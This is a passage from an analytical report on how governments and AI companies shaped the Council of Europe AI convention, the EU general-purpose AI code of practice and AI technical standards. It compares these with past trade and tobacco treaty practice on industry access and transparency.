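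There is better direct evidence for state interest than for industry influence. The American position matched the limits of executive power quite closely. The Americans accepted rules for private companies working on behalf of public agencies, because Congress had already given the executive authority over those arrangements, and refused rules for other private companies. They also wanted the convention to cover national security uses of AI, which was not among the companies' main aims. They argued that governments that abuse human rights, such as China's, could then join only by accepting limits on their security services. The EU refused because its member governments had given the Commission no mandate on security.

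Domestic legal limits explain why the United States would not accept duties for companies, but not why it objected so strongly to having to ask for an exemption. Under the opt-out model, it could have signed the convention and exempted its companies. Hoxtell argues that the opt-in spared Washington the political inconvenience of openly exempting companies from a human rights treaty. This served the government's own interest, but it also helped the companies, since nobody had to defend an exemption for them in public.

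The match could also be a coincidence, with companies and governments wanting a similar treaty for separate reasons. This explains the general design well. European governments wanted broad principles because these would attract more countries, and the chair, Schneider, argued that a binding treaty had to leave states room to adapt it to their own laws. Companies like broad principles because they impose few specific costs. Coincidence explains the clause on private companies less convincingly, since governments disagreed about it for months and the Americans held out for a result that their own companies preferred.

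The companies' silence is only weak evidence for choosing between these explanations. They would have stayed quiet if they had already won at home, if they trusted the US delegation to hold firm, or if they did not care about a treaty that would let Washington exempt them anyway.

On the available evidence, state interest best explains what the US delegation did, and industry influence is a reasonable but unproven explanation of the domestic law that constrained it. The evidence of industry influence falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because nobody has identified a deliberate action by industry that caused the shift. Researchers still lack the records in Washington, but they could go further here than in most trade cases. The February and July 2023 drafts are public, and the Statewatch leak includes comments from corporations, so anyone can check which requests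 came before which changes.

### Signatures and ratifications

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, and Eunews reports that three months must then pass. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories. The EU counts as one of them, though it signed on behalf of its 27 member states.

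| When they signed | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, European Union, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom, United States |
| November 2024 | Montenegro |
| 2025 | Canada, Japan, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine, Uruguay, Bosnia and Herzegovina |
| January to June 2026 | Armenia, North Macedonia, Albania |

Only the EU, on 15 May 2026, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, on 28 October, have ratified the convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council's November bulletin listed no others. The convention needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from member states because the EU is not a member of the Council. It cannot take effect before March 2027.

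The five governments that Akin named as supporters of the opt-in have all signed, but none has ratified. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The negotiators loosened the clause on companies partly to secure the American signature, which has so far brought the treaty no closer to taking effect. They could hardly have known this in March 2024, and the concession may still help persuade other countries to ratify. Canada, Israel and Moldova said in April 2026 that they were working to speed up ratification. But making a concession to win a signature is risky, because the next government may have no interest in ratifying.

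### Who takes part in the follow-up

Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties will oversee it, discuss how to interpret it and consider amendments. Until then, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which started work on 1 January 2026, is responsible for these tasks (Council of Europe's *New Committee Established*).

CDNET first met in April 2026. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) names 34 organisations admitted as observers, 24 of them carried over from the negotiating committee. They include AlgorithmWatch's Swiss branch, the European Trade Union Confederation, The Future Society, two international standards bodies and the ICC. Only a few of the 34 represent business, a very different balance from that on the American trade committees.

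Companies also have their own route to participation. The Council of Europe's *Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET)* says that private sector participants include companies and associations that have exchanged letters with the organisation under its partnership with digital businesses. Civil society groups need the committee's approval, which a single government can delay. When Türkiye objected to admitting the International Network Against Cyber Hate, the committee at first accepted the objection and closed the matter. The Netherlands had it reopened the next day, but members could not agree whether to refer it to the Council's ministers and postponed the decision to June.

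This difference means that a government can block a critic more easily than a company that already has a partnership, though there is no sign that the Council designed it to favour companies. The simplest remedy would be one admission procedure for critics and companies.

A seat on CDNET may matter more than a seat in the plenaries did, because the committee is filling in details the convention leaves open. It is expanding HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council developed with Britain's Alan Turing Institute. It has also set up a working group on guidelines for public bodies that buy AI. Companies that sell to governments have a commercial interest in those guidelines and may have more to say about them than they did about the treaty.

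In October 2026, Microsoft and the Council of Europe signed a framework agreement in Strasbourg to cooperate on AI and responsible technological development (Daws, 2026, *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement*). The Council of Europe (2026) says the aim is to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The agreement shows that Microsoft has access to the organisation, and probably that there is goodwill on both sides, but it is not evidence that Microsoft has changed any guidance.

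States will write the rules for the permanent conference after the convention takes effect, so the countries that ratify early will decide how much outsiders can see and how far they can take part. The EU is by far the largest party to have ratified, which puts the Commission in a good position to insist on the openness it gave up in 2023.

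## The EU code of practice and technical standards for AI

The EU plans to apply the Council of Europe convention to companies through its AI Act, a 2024 law that is much more specific than the convention but leaves most of the technical detail to other documents. The document for the most capable models is a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2024 and 2025 while developers, campaigners and governments commented on each version. Private standards bodies are still writing the details for products such as hiring software and medical devices.

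The code is an instrument of EU law, not a treaty, but it applies in 27 countries and most of the leading developers it covers are American. It is the fullest example so far of cross-border rules on severe AI risk that developers helped to shape.

### What the code does in law

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. Anyone who offers one in the EU must document it and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million,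 whichever is higher.

The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the code spells out how to meet them. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show compliance by following the code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods would.

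A company that doesn't sign the code has to design its own way to comply and convince the Commission's AI Office that it works. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), a former Commission director and a researcher at The Future Society argue that this takes much more effort than signing. The code is voluntary, but most companies will therefore find it easier to sign.

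### Thirteen chairs and a thousand participants

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered the assessment of systemic risk, technical ways to reduce it, and how companies should govern it.

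Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session in September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They came from AI developers, companies that build on their models, copyright owners, universities and campaign groups. Member states and foreign public bodies also followed the work. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and participants could comment in meetings or in writing. The first draft drew 354 written submissions.

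Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft was published. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) names that workshop and a public consultation as the sources for the draft. Campaign groups could answer the consultation, but the working groups did not discuss a draft until the week after it came out. Developers could therefore talk to the chairs at the stage when outsiders probably have the most influence.

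*Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, compares the access that AI developers and other participants had to the drafting of the code. Fifteen of the companies invited to the developer workshops, nearly half, were American. The other participants, from some 350 organisations, mostly attended crowded online meetings. They could submit questions beforehand and vote for the ones they wanted answered, but could not unmute themselves. The chairs held a workshop for civil society only after the third draft, and one participant recalls hearing then that only minor changes were still possible.

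Both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying, and many of their sources are anonymous. But the Commission's own description of the process confirms the main point, since it says that developers were invited to dedicated workshops in addition to the plenary. A Commission spokesperson told Euronews, though, that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*).

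The workshops are easy to defend because developers know how long an evaluation takes and which tests give misleading results, and the AI Act specifically lets the AI Office invite them to help draw up codes. The Act gives civil society only a supporting role, so the Office could have consulted campaigners much less. The lack of a public record is harder to justify. The European Commission promised in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) to share minutes of the workshops with all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received them.

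The process may have become less equal towards the end. In June 2025 Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission had let only a few leading American companies see the latest version, but they didn't identify a document or source for the claim. If they are right, these companies briefly had the kind of access that American trade advisors have, without any formal system to authorise it.

Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants in drafting the code heavily outnumbered developers. This was true, but most of the thousand participants had far less contact with the chairs than developers did. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some civil society groups praised the process as inclusive but said its pace and technical demands were barriers to taking part.

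Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and the think tank CEPS counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments. Summaries can shape what drafters notice, especially with hundreds of submissions, but nobody has identified one that distorted a participant's views.

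### What changed in the safety chapter

The drafts are public and some of the companies' requests have leaked, so outsiders can compare the two. Two of the disputed points were whether developers had to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination and whether outside experts had to evaluate the riskiest models.

| Version | Large-scale illegal discrimination | Evaluation by outside experts |
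|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the list of systemic risks | A separate measure on independent assessment |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still on the list, but the draft adds a category of optional risks | Developers could opt out fairly easily |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Moved to the optional category | Harder to opt out |
| Final code, July 2025 | Not among the four risks every developer must assess | Required, with exceptions |

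The treatment of discrimination is the best-documented case of companies getting what they asked for. Google and Microsoft sent papers to EU governments arguing that discrimination should be an optional risk, and Corporate Europe Observatory found identical wording in the two companies' papers. The third draft of the code then made discrimination an optional risk. The companies must have made the request after the second draft, which introduced the optional category, so the order of events is consistent with their having influenced the change.

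Other explanations are possible. The chairs may have reached the same view from the AI Act, which defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A small, cheap model can also discriminate against job applicants, so a lawyer could reasonably conclude that discrimination doesn't belong on the list. But the same definition refers to harm to fundamental rights, which supports the critics. The Commission was also under pressure to regulate business less strictly. In February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden".

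The identical wording does not prove that the two companies coordinated, although Corporate Europe Observatory treats it as proof. The companies may well have coordinated, but a trade association might have supplied the sentence to both. Either way, the wording shows how the companies lobbied but doesn't explain why the chairs agreed.

In a letter to Virkkunen quoted in ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), several lawmakers who had negotiated the Act accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a text that the legislature had agreed on. The accusation is close to Carpenter's proposed benchmark for capture, which is an agency's departure from its statute. The letter is good evidence of what the lawmakers had intended, but courts interpret laws mainly by their wording.

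The final code names four risks that developers of these models must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more say over which ones count. The narrower list may improve protection against catastrophic harm, because it concentrates testing on the worst outcomes. But it gives less protection to people who suffer discrimination by systems built on these models. Other parts of the Act, such as the rules for hiring software, protect some of them.

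The third draft of the code made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from outside evaluation than the second had, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Tech industry bodies complained about "burdensome" external risk assessments, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* (2025). A group that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked the chairs to make independent checks mandatory, the news site Pulse-Z reported. The Ada Lovelace Institute also said that the third draft had considerably diluted the first draft's safeguards overall, and that protections for whistleblowers seemed weaker.

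The final code was a compromise that kept outside evaluation but with two main exceptions. A developer can skip it if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal while there are few qualified evaluators. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, WITNESS, a human rights group, regrets that the final text lacks a stronger requirement.

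Companies did better on copyright, where they lobbied hardest. Earlier drafts called for developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. The third draft replaced this with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Google and Microsoft had objected that the earlier measures would make them prove their own compliance. Publishers and authors lost ground even though they had more at stake and were better organised than most campaign groups.

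EU officials rejected the claim that industry pressure had weakened the code, according to Dawn (2025). In the statement that opens the final safety chapter, the chairs describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. The most useful evidence would be their reasons for each change, which they haven't published. Hundreds of people commented on every draft, and some may have made the same requests as Google and Microsoft.

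The evidence indicates that industry influenced the code's provisions on discrimination and probably those on copyright, but not that it captured the code as a whole. Developers accepted outside evaluation, incident reporting and a duty to report to the AI Office on the riskiest models. Few if any wanted these as legal expectations, although several already did some of this voluntarily.

### The threat not to sign

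Developers had leverage that no other participant had, because a voluntary code that they did not sign would look like a failure. Meta's chief lobbyist said in early 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

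Nemitz and Oueslati think the Commission undervalued its own position. The AI Act lets the Commission give a code general validity throughout the EU by a formal decision, whether or not companies sign. The Commission could also write its own rules if no adequate code existed. A developer that refuses to sign still has to obey the Act, so the Commission loses only some prestige and convenience.

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. Google signed with reservations, but said that the final version came "closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals", according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* (2025).

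By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Cohere and Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. Most leading American developers have therefore accepted the safety chapter, but no major Chinese developer has.

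xAI's choice is interesting, since one might expect a company to object most to safety rules. It suggests that the safety chapter asks for little that a frontier developer finds intolerable. That could mean that it is sensibly designed or that it is too weak, and signatures can't tell the two apart.

The Commission said it would focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code (European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025)). Bertuzzi expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines (*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025)). The AI Office now also chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the code consistently. This gives developers another private channel to the regulator, and the questions of interpretation raised there may matter as much as the code's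 original wording.

A 2026 complaint to the European Ombudsman illustrates how hard it is to correct the code. The Act requires developers to keep information on the energy their models use, but the code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. When a member of the European Parliament asked the Commission to bring the code into line with the Act, the Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry. If the Commission is right about its powers, a gap left in the code during drafting can remain until the next revision.

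### Who writes the technical standards

The code's chairs saw it as temporary, and the preamble to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) calls it a bridge until the EU adopts harmonised standards for general-purpose models. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission approves it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Few firms will forgo that benefit, so whoever writes the standard largely decides what the law requires in practice.

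For now, the Commission has requested AI standards only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021, is responsible for the work. Experts join through their national standards bodies and draft the standards in working groups. National delegations vote on the drafts.

A multinational can join the national standards body in every country where it has a branch. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) quotes an expert who heard people from seven countries voice similar opinions, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although heads of delegation must present the position their members have agreed.

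JTC 21 has no public membership list, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they were members. It found 143 and sorted them by employer. It also counted members of some national committees that feed into JTC 21.

| Committee | Companies and consultancies | Civil society |
|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, 143 members identified | 78 (55 percent) | 13 (9 percent) |
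| French committee | More than half | 4 percent |
| British committee, 89 members | More than half | 2 members |
| Dutch committee, 52 members | 30 members | Fewer groups than Philips had branches |

Twenty-four of the 78 business members of JTC 21 worked for consultancies, which do not have to disclose their clients. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms and nearly a quarter from American ones. The American companies sent more people each, including four from Microsoft and four from IBM.

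The count may be skewed toward people who promote their committee work on LinkedIn. It also missed at least a quarter of the registered experts, since the European Commission said there were more than 200. But the Commission accepted the main finding in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), where it acknowledged that industry was the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards.

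A year later, in a reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission (2026) gave a different picture. It cited a March 2025 survey by JTC 21's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed, or people from outside industry may have been more likely to respond. An "independent" might also be a consultant with corporate clients. The survey results are on a members-only platform, so the public can't check them.

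Headcounts are also a poor measure of who does the work. An officer of one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the discussions closely and at most five write the text. Campaigners can be among them. A body that represents small businesses leads the working group on risk management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group. The EU pays both organisations to take part in standards work, but they can't vote on the result.

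### The fight over an international standard

European committees often start from international texts. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, 35 percent of CEN's standards and 81 percent of CENELEC's were copied directly from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). These two bodies run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, where each country has one national member. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that adopting SC 42's work directly may further reduce the influence of weaker European groups.

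Companies seem to be even more prominent in SC 42 than in JTC 21. In early 2025 a Huawei vice-president chaired SC 42, and company employees led many of its working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify the editors of seven standards, six of which had an editor from a company. There is no recent count of all SC 42's members, and the best figures for ISO as a whole date from 2004, when industry and consultants made up half of the participants.

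The main test of this influence concerned ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. An expert who sat on both committees said that American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it to meet the AI Act's requirement for quality management. An editor from Microsoft worked on both the standard and its European version. But the standard covers an organisation's procedures, while the Act regulates products. The standard also treats risk as risk to the organisation, so a company that followed it could weigh a danger to people's rights against its own profits.

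JTC 21 went through the text line by line and kept only what fitted, and the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for that part of the Act. The dispute caused a delay of more than a year. Some interviewees suspected the companies of wanting the delay, but there is no proof.

The companies lost here because a law already stated whose risk mattered, and officials were willing to compare the standard with it. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 the Commission reviewed all of the committee's draft standards and found several problems. SC 42 has no comparable law or reviewer. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that the government institutes that test advanced models could advise national delegations to SC 42, partly to prevent industry capture. This would cost fairly little, but an institute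 can only advise a delegation that wants its advice.

### Secrecy, and the Ombudsman's decision

JTC 21's agendas, minutes and working papers are confidential, and its code of conduct limits what members may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, including disclosure of members' employers and consultants' clients. The Commission replied that those rules also bar conflicts of interest and so would exclude every company that makes AI systems.

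That is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but it doesn't justify hiding who the members work for. The American trade system also includes people who speak for their employers, but it publishes their names and employers.

The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 and closed it on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, because the Commission reviews standards meaningfully before approving them and is working to involve civil society. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent. The decision concerned the Commission's conduct, so it did not settle whether companies have too much influence on the committee.

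### How trade law gives standards weight

International standards are voluntary, but the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives them legal force indirectly. Under Article 2.4, a government that writes a mandatory rule for a product must base it on any relevant international standard, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, if the rule serves an aim such as safety or health and follows the standard, WTO judges presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

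Suppose Brazil required AI-based medical scanners to pass a stricter error test than the one in an ISO/IEC standard, and an exporting country complained. A WTO panel would ask whether the standard was relevant, whether Brazil had used it as a basis for its rule, and whether it was good enough for Brazil's purpose. In a 2002 case about which fish could be sold as "sardines", the WTO's Appellate Body held that the complaining country must prove that the standard is good enough. Peru did, and the EU had to change its rule.

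Companies that shape a text in SC 42 can therefore affect laws in countries where they never lobbied. Brazil could still win, for example by showing that the standard measured risk to the manufacturer rather than to patients, as the EU found with ISO/IEC 42001. But its regulators would need the expertise to make that argument, and many smaller countries would find it easier to copy the standard.

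WTO law sets some conditions for the bodies that write standards. In a 2012 dispute over dolphin-safe tuna labels, the Appellate Body refused to recognise a standard because the organisation behind it was not open to all WTO members. SC 42 would probably pass that test, since any country's national body can apply to join. The test concerns which countries can join, so a committee could pass it even if every delegation consisted of company employees. A WTO committee has also adopted principles of transparency, openness and impartiality for standards work, which CEN and CENELEC have endorsed in an agreement with the Commission.

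The agreement's effect on advanced AI is limited for now. It covers goods, so it clearly applies to a scanner but perhaps not to an online chatbot, which looks more like a service. Governments can also invoke national security. And since the Appellate Body stopped functioning in December 2019, a government that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing. Trade negotiators could remove the limit to goods. CCIA wants a USMCA annex on AI to include a promise to rely on industry-developed standards. That promise would extend a similar duty to AI services, without the WTO's requirement that the standards body be open to every country.

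## Four other ways treaty-makers have handled industry

The EU worked closely with companies on its code of practice and technical standards for AI. Governments have handled industry differently in other negotiations. In trade talks with the United States, the EU published its own proposals. Under the WHO's tobacco treaty, officials are supposed to avoid the industry. Under the ozone treaty, company experts advise on technology but not on policy. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical companies helped design the inspections now used at their own plants.

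None of these cases shows the effect of its rule alone, because the industries also differed in whether they supported or opposed an agreement and whether governments needed their data.

| Case | Industry's role | Did the industry want an agreement? | Did governments need its data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU–US trade talks | Lobbies as before, while the EU publishes its proposals | Mostly yes | For some rules |
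| Tobacco | Meets officials only when regulation requires it | No | Very little |
| Ozone | Supplies experts to a panel that may not recommend policy | Yes, once it had substitutes to sell | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Helped to design inspections and hosts them | Mostly yes | Yes |

### Publishing the EU's proposals in the TTIP talks

The EU and the United States began negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) in 2013. Like the TPP, it covered far more than tariffs, including rules on food safety, cars, chemicals and medicines. In July 2013 the EU's chief negotiator told the American side that the EU would keep negotiating texts, proposals and even emails about their substance confidential, as far as EU law allowed.

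The EU moved a long way from that position in eighteen months. In July 2014 the European Ombudsman opened inquiries into the secrecy of the talks. The Council, which represents the member states, published its negotiating mandate that October, more than a year after it leaked. In November the Commission promised to publish every negotiating text it shared with member states and the European Parliament. On 7 January 2015 it put its first legal proposals online, which it said it had never done before in bilateral trade talks (European Commission, 2015).

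The Commission still withheld its offers on tariffs, services, investment and public procurement, which it called the essence of the confidential part. The TPP dispute suggested roughly the same distinction, between tentative offers and proposed rules. The Commission also withheld American papers and the joint drafts combining both sides' wording.

The Ombudsman accepted that negotiators need some secrecy but objected to a blanket rule keeping the joint drafts secret. The Ombudsman said that if the United States wanted a document withheld, it should give a reason based on a legitimate interest, not just displeasure. Early publication would also let negotiators learn about problems while they could still fix them. The Commission replied that the United States had explicitly asked it not to publish, so the public saw joint drafts only when Greenpeace released leaked copies in 2016.

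The Ombudsman also wanted the Commission to consider every TTIP paper for publication as soon as officials had finished it. The trade department had already assessed 807 documents in response to 30 requests, and released 520 of them in whole or in part. The Ombudsman argued that more requests were certain to come, so officials would have to review the papers at some stage. The Commission refused, calling the proposal a disproportionate burden.

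The Ombudsman's inquiry probably helped, but others were also pushing for openness. The Commission's new president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had told the incoming trade commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, to make the talks more open. Coremans (2017), in *From Access to Documents to Consumption of Information*, adds that the Commission had a motive to keep members of the Parliament informed. The Parliament had already rejected ACTA, and informing its members made it less likely to reject TTIP too.

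The Parliament gained most from the new policy. At first only a core group of its members could read restricted EU papers. From early 2015 all members could, and by the end of that year they could also read the joint drafts in a secure room. National legislators got the same access in their own capitals in spring 2016.

Coremans also found that officials used closed briefings to pass on information they did not want to put in writing. Her later article, *Opening up by closing off* (Journal of European Public Policy, 2019), argues that greater transparency pushed exchanges between the Commission and the Parliament into informal channels. Publishing documents therefore doesn't guarantee a full record, because officials can adjust what they write down.

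#### The advisory group

In January 2014, a year before it published its proposals, the Commission set up an advisory group of 16 people from business, trade unions, consumer organisations and other groups. *Transparency & Engagement in the TTIP* (2014), by the European consumer federation BEUC, whose director-general was a member, describes how the group worked. Members could read paper copies of EU documents in a room at the Commission and take notes on watermarked paper. They often saw a text only days before the public did, or after the Americans had it. They saw no joint drafts. The Commission let them bring in outside experts just once, to read a draft chapter on food safety and plant and animal health.

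BEUC wanted a secure website where members and their experts could mark up the drafts. It cited the American trade committees as the model, while criticising them for being dominated by industry. The European group was better balanced than the American committees but had less access.

#### Did publication change who was heard?

Campaigners and researchers have counted the Commission's lobby meetings. The first two rows below come from Corporate Europe Observatory's research, reproduced in Stop Corporate Impunity's *TTIP a corporate lobbying paradise*. The last comes from Kergueno (2025), *New data, more corporate access*, an analysis for Transparency International's EU office.

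| Period | Officials counted | Meetings | With public interest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 to February 2014 | Trade department, on TTIP | 597 | 9 percent |
| Six months from November 2014 | Trade commissioner, private office and director-general, on TTIP | 121 | 17 percent |
| December 2024 to early April 2025 | All Commission managers, on any subject | 5,813 | 16 percent |

The share for public interest groups nearly doubled between the first two periods, but the two counts cover different people. The earlier one used internal files on the whole trade department. The later one covered only the senior officials who had to declare their meetings, and politicians have more reason than negotiators to be seen with campaigners. Transparency International's *Lobby meetings with EU policy-makers dominated by corporate interests* points out that the disclosure rules did not cover the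 TTIP negotiating team. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Agribusiness is the biggest lobbyist on the EU-US trade deal* gave business 92 percent of 560 contacts, because it also counted replies to public consultations and open meetings.

In December 2024, the Commission began requiring all its managers to publish their meetings, which extended the requirement to about 1,100 more officials. Kergueno's figures count a meeting once for each organisation present, so they overstate the number of meetings. Even so, a decade of greater disclosure has not made the meetings balanced.

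Business did get some of what it wanted in the EU's early TTIP positions. In November 2012 the employers' federation BusinessEurope and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce met Commission officials about their proposal for "regulatory cooperation", which would give companies more say while each side was still planning its rules. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, an EU position that leaked a year later largely accommodated them. When the EU's position on financial rules leaked in early 2014, a manager at the lobby group TheCityUK said "a bystander would have thought it came straight out of our brochure". The order of events in both cases is consistent with influence, though lobbyists like to claim credit. The US Treasury opposed the financial chapter, much as financial regulators are thought to have done in the TPP. The governments never finished TTIP, so there is no final text to check for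 industry's influence.

Both episodes became public through leaks. Since 2015, outsiders have been able to make the same comparison using published proposals, which is probably the policy's most useful effect for anyone trying to trace influence.

In *How Much Is Enough*, Gheyle and De Ville (2017) examined what different groups wanted from openness by analysing 49 submissions to the Ombudsman's consultation (26 from non-governmental organisations, 16 from business and seven from unions). Business groups were mostly satisfied and asked for clearer explanations to the public. The other groups wanted the texts themselves and a say in them. The Commission gave them many more documents but hardly any new ways to take part. Gheyle and De Ville attribute the companies' satisfaction partly to their well-established informal contacts. They concede that some critics may have used secrecy as a rallying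 point because they disliked the agreement itself, and their evidence cannot rule this out.

The best sign that outsiders changed the EU's position comes from a consultation held before the new policy. In 2014 the Commission suspended talks on a chapter that would let foreign investors sue governments before private arbitrators, published sample wording and asked for comments. It received about 150,000 replies, many of them copies of a campaign's standard answers. Corporate Europe Observatory says 97 percent of the replies were hostile. In 2015 the Commission proposed a standing investment court with appointed judges instead. Critics thought this kept too many of the investors' rights, but it was a substantial change, and it followed a consultation that gave people specific wording to criticise.

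The EU could be this open because the other side already had the documents it was publishing, and because the vote against ACTA had made secrecy look riskier than disclosure. Companies had little reason to resist, because they broadly supported the talks and did not depend on secrecy for their meetings. The Commission extended its publication policy to other trade talks in 2015, and publication became routine, but it could still let formal participation lapse. The mixed advisory group's successor, an expert group on trade agreements, was weaker and ran from December 2017 until its mandate expired at the end of 2019, according to the European Commission's *Expert groups*. *Trade*, a joint letter published by the European industry federation Orgalim, supported renewing the group because members could discuss proposals in detail with lead negotiators.

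### Keeping the tobacco industry at a distance

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which took effect in 2005, commits governments to measures such as advertising bans, health warnings and smoke-free public places. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". The guidelines governments adopted for the article in 2008 start from the premise of a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health.

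The guidelines contain eight recommendations, divided into 34 more specific ones. The main rule, as Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) summarises it, is that officials should deal with the industry only when, and as far as, strictly necessary to regulate it. The rule covers anyone in government who could contribute to tobacco policy, not only health officials. Governments should also hold any necessary meetings openly, and refuse partnerships, voluntary codes and offers to draft laws.

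A health ministry that wants graphic warnings on cigarette packs may ask a manufacturer how long its printers need to change the packs, and publish a record of the meeting. If the company offers a draft of the regulation, the ministry should turn it down. A cleared advisor in the American trade system, by contrast, could read the government's draft and suggest changes.

Governments have only partly implemented the guidelines. Researchers checked 155 parties against 24 of the recommendations and found that governments had implemented 16 percent of those recommendations. Among the parties that had implemented any, 83 percent had introduced less than a third. Most of the compliance came from existing general ethics rules, which seldom covered everyone who makes tobacco policy.

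More recent work describes good practice more than it measures results. GGTC (2025), a handbook from a centre that promotes Article 5.3, compares the official guidance in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, which differs in the officials it covers and what they must disclose. It also describes how Finland kept the tobacco industry out of an environmental scheme for managing waste from companies' products. Such schemes can give a company regular contact with officials who don't think of themselves as making health policy.

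Assunta (2018), in *Good country practices in the implementation of WHO FCTC Article 5.3*, a report for the convention's secretariat, credits many governments with progress. But many also told the secretariat that industry interference was still the biggest obstacle to tobacco control. Some of these complaints may reflect better awareness, since officials trained to notice lobbying will report more of it. None of these studies isolates the effect of Article 5.3 on tobacco laws or smoking rates. That would be very hard, because the governments that follow it most closely were probably already the most committed to tobacco control.

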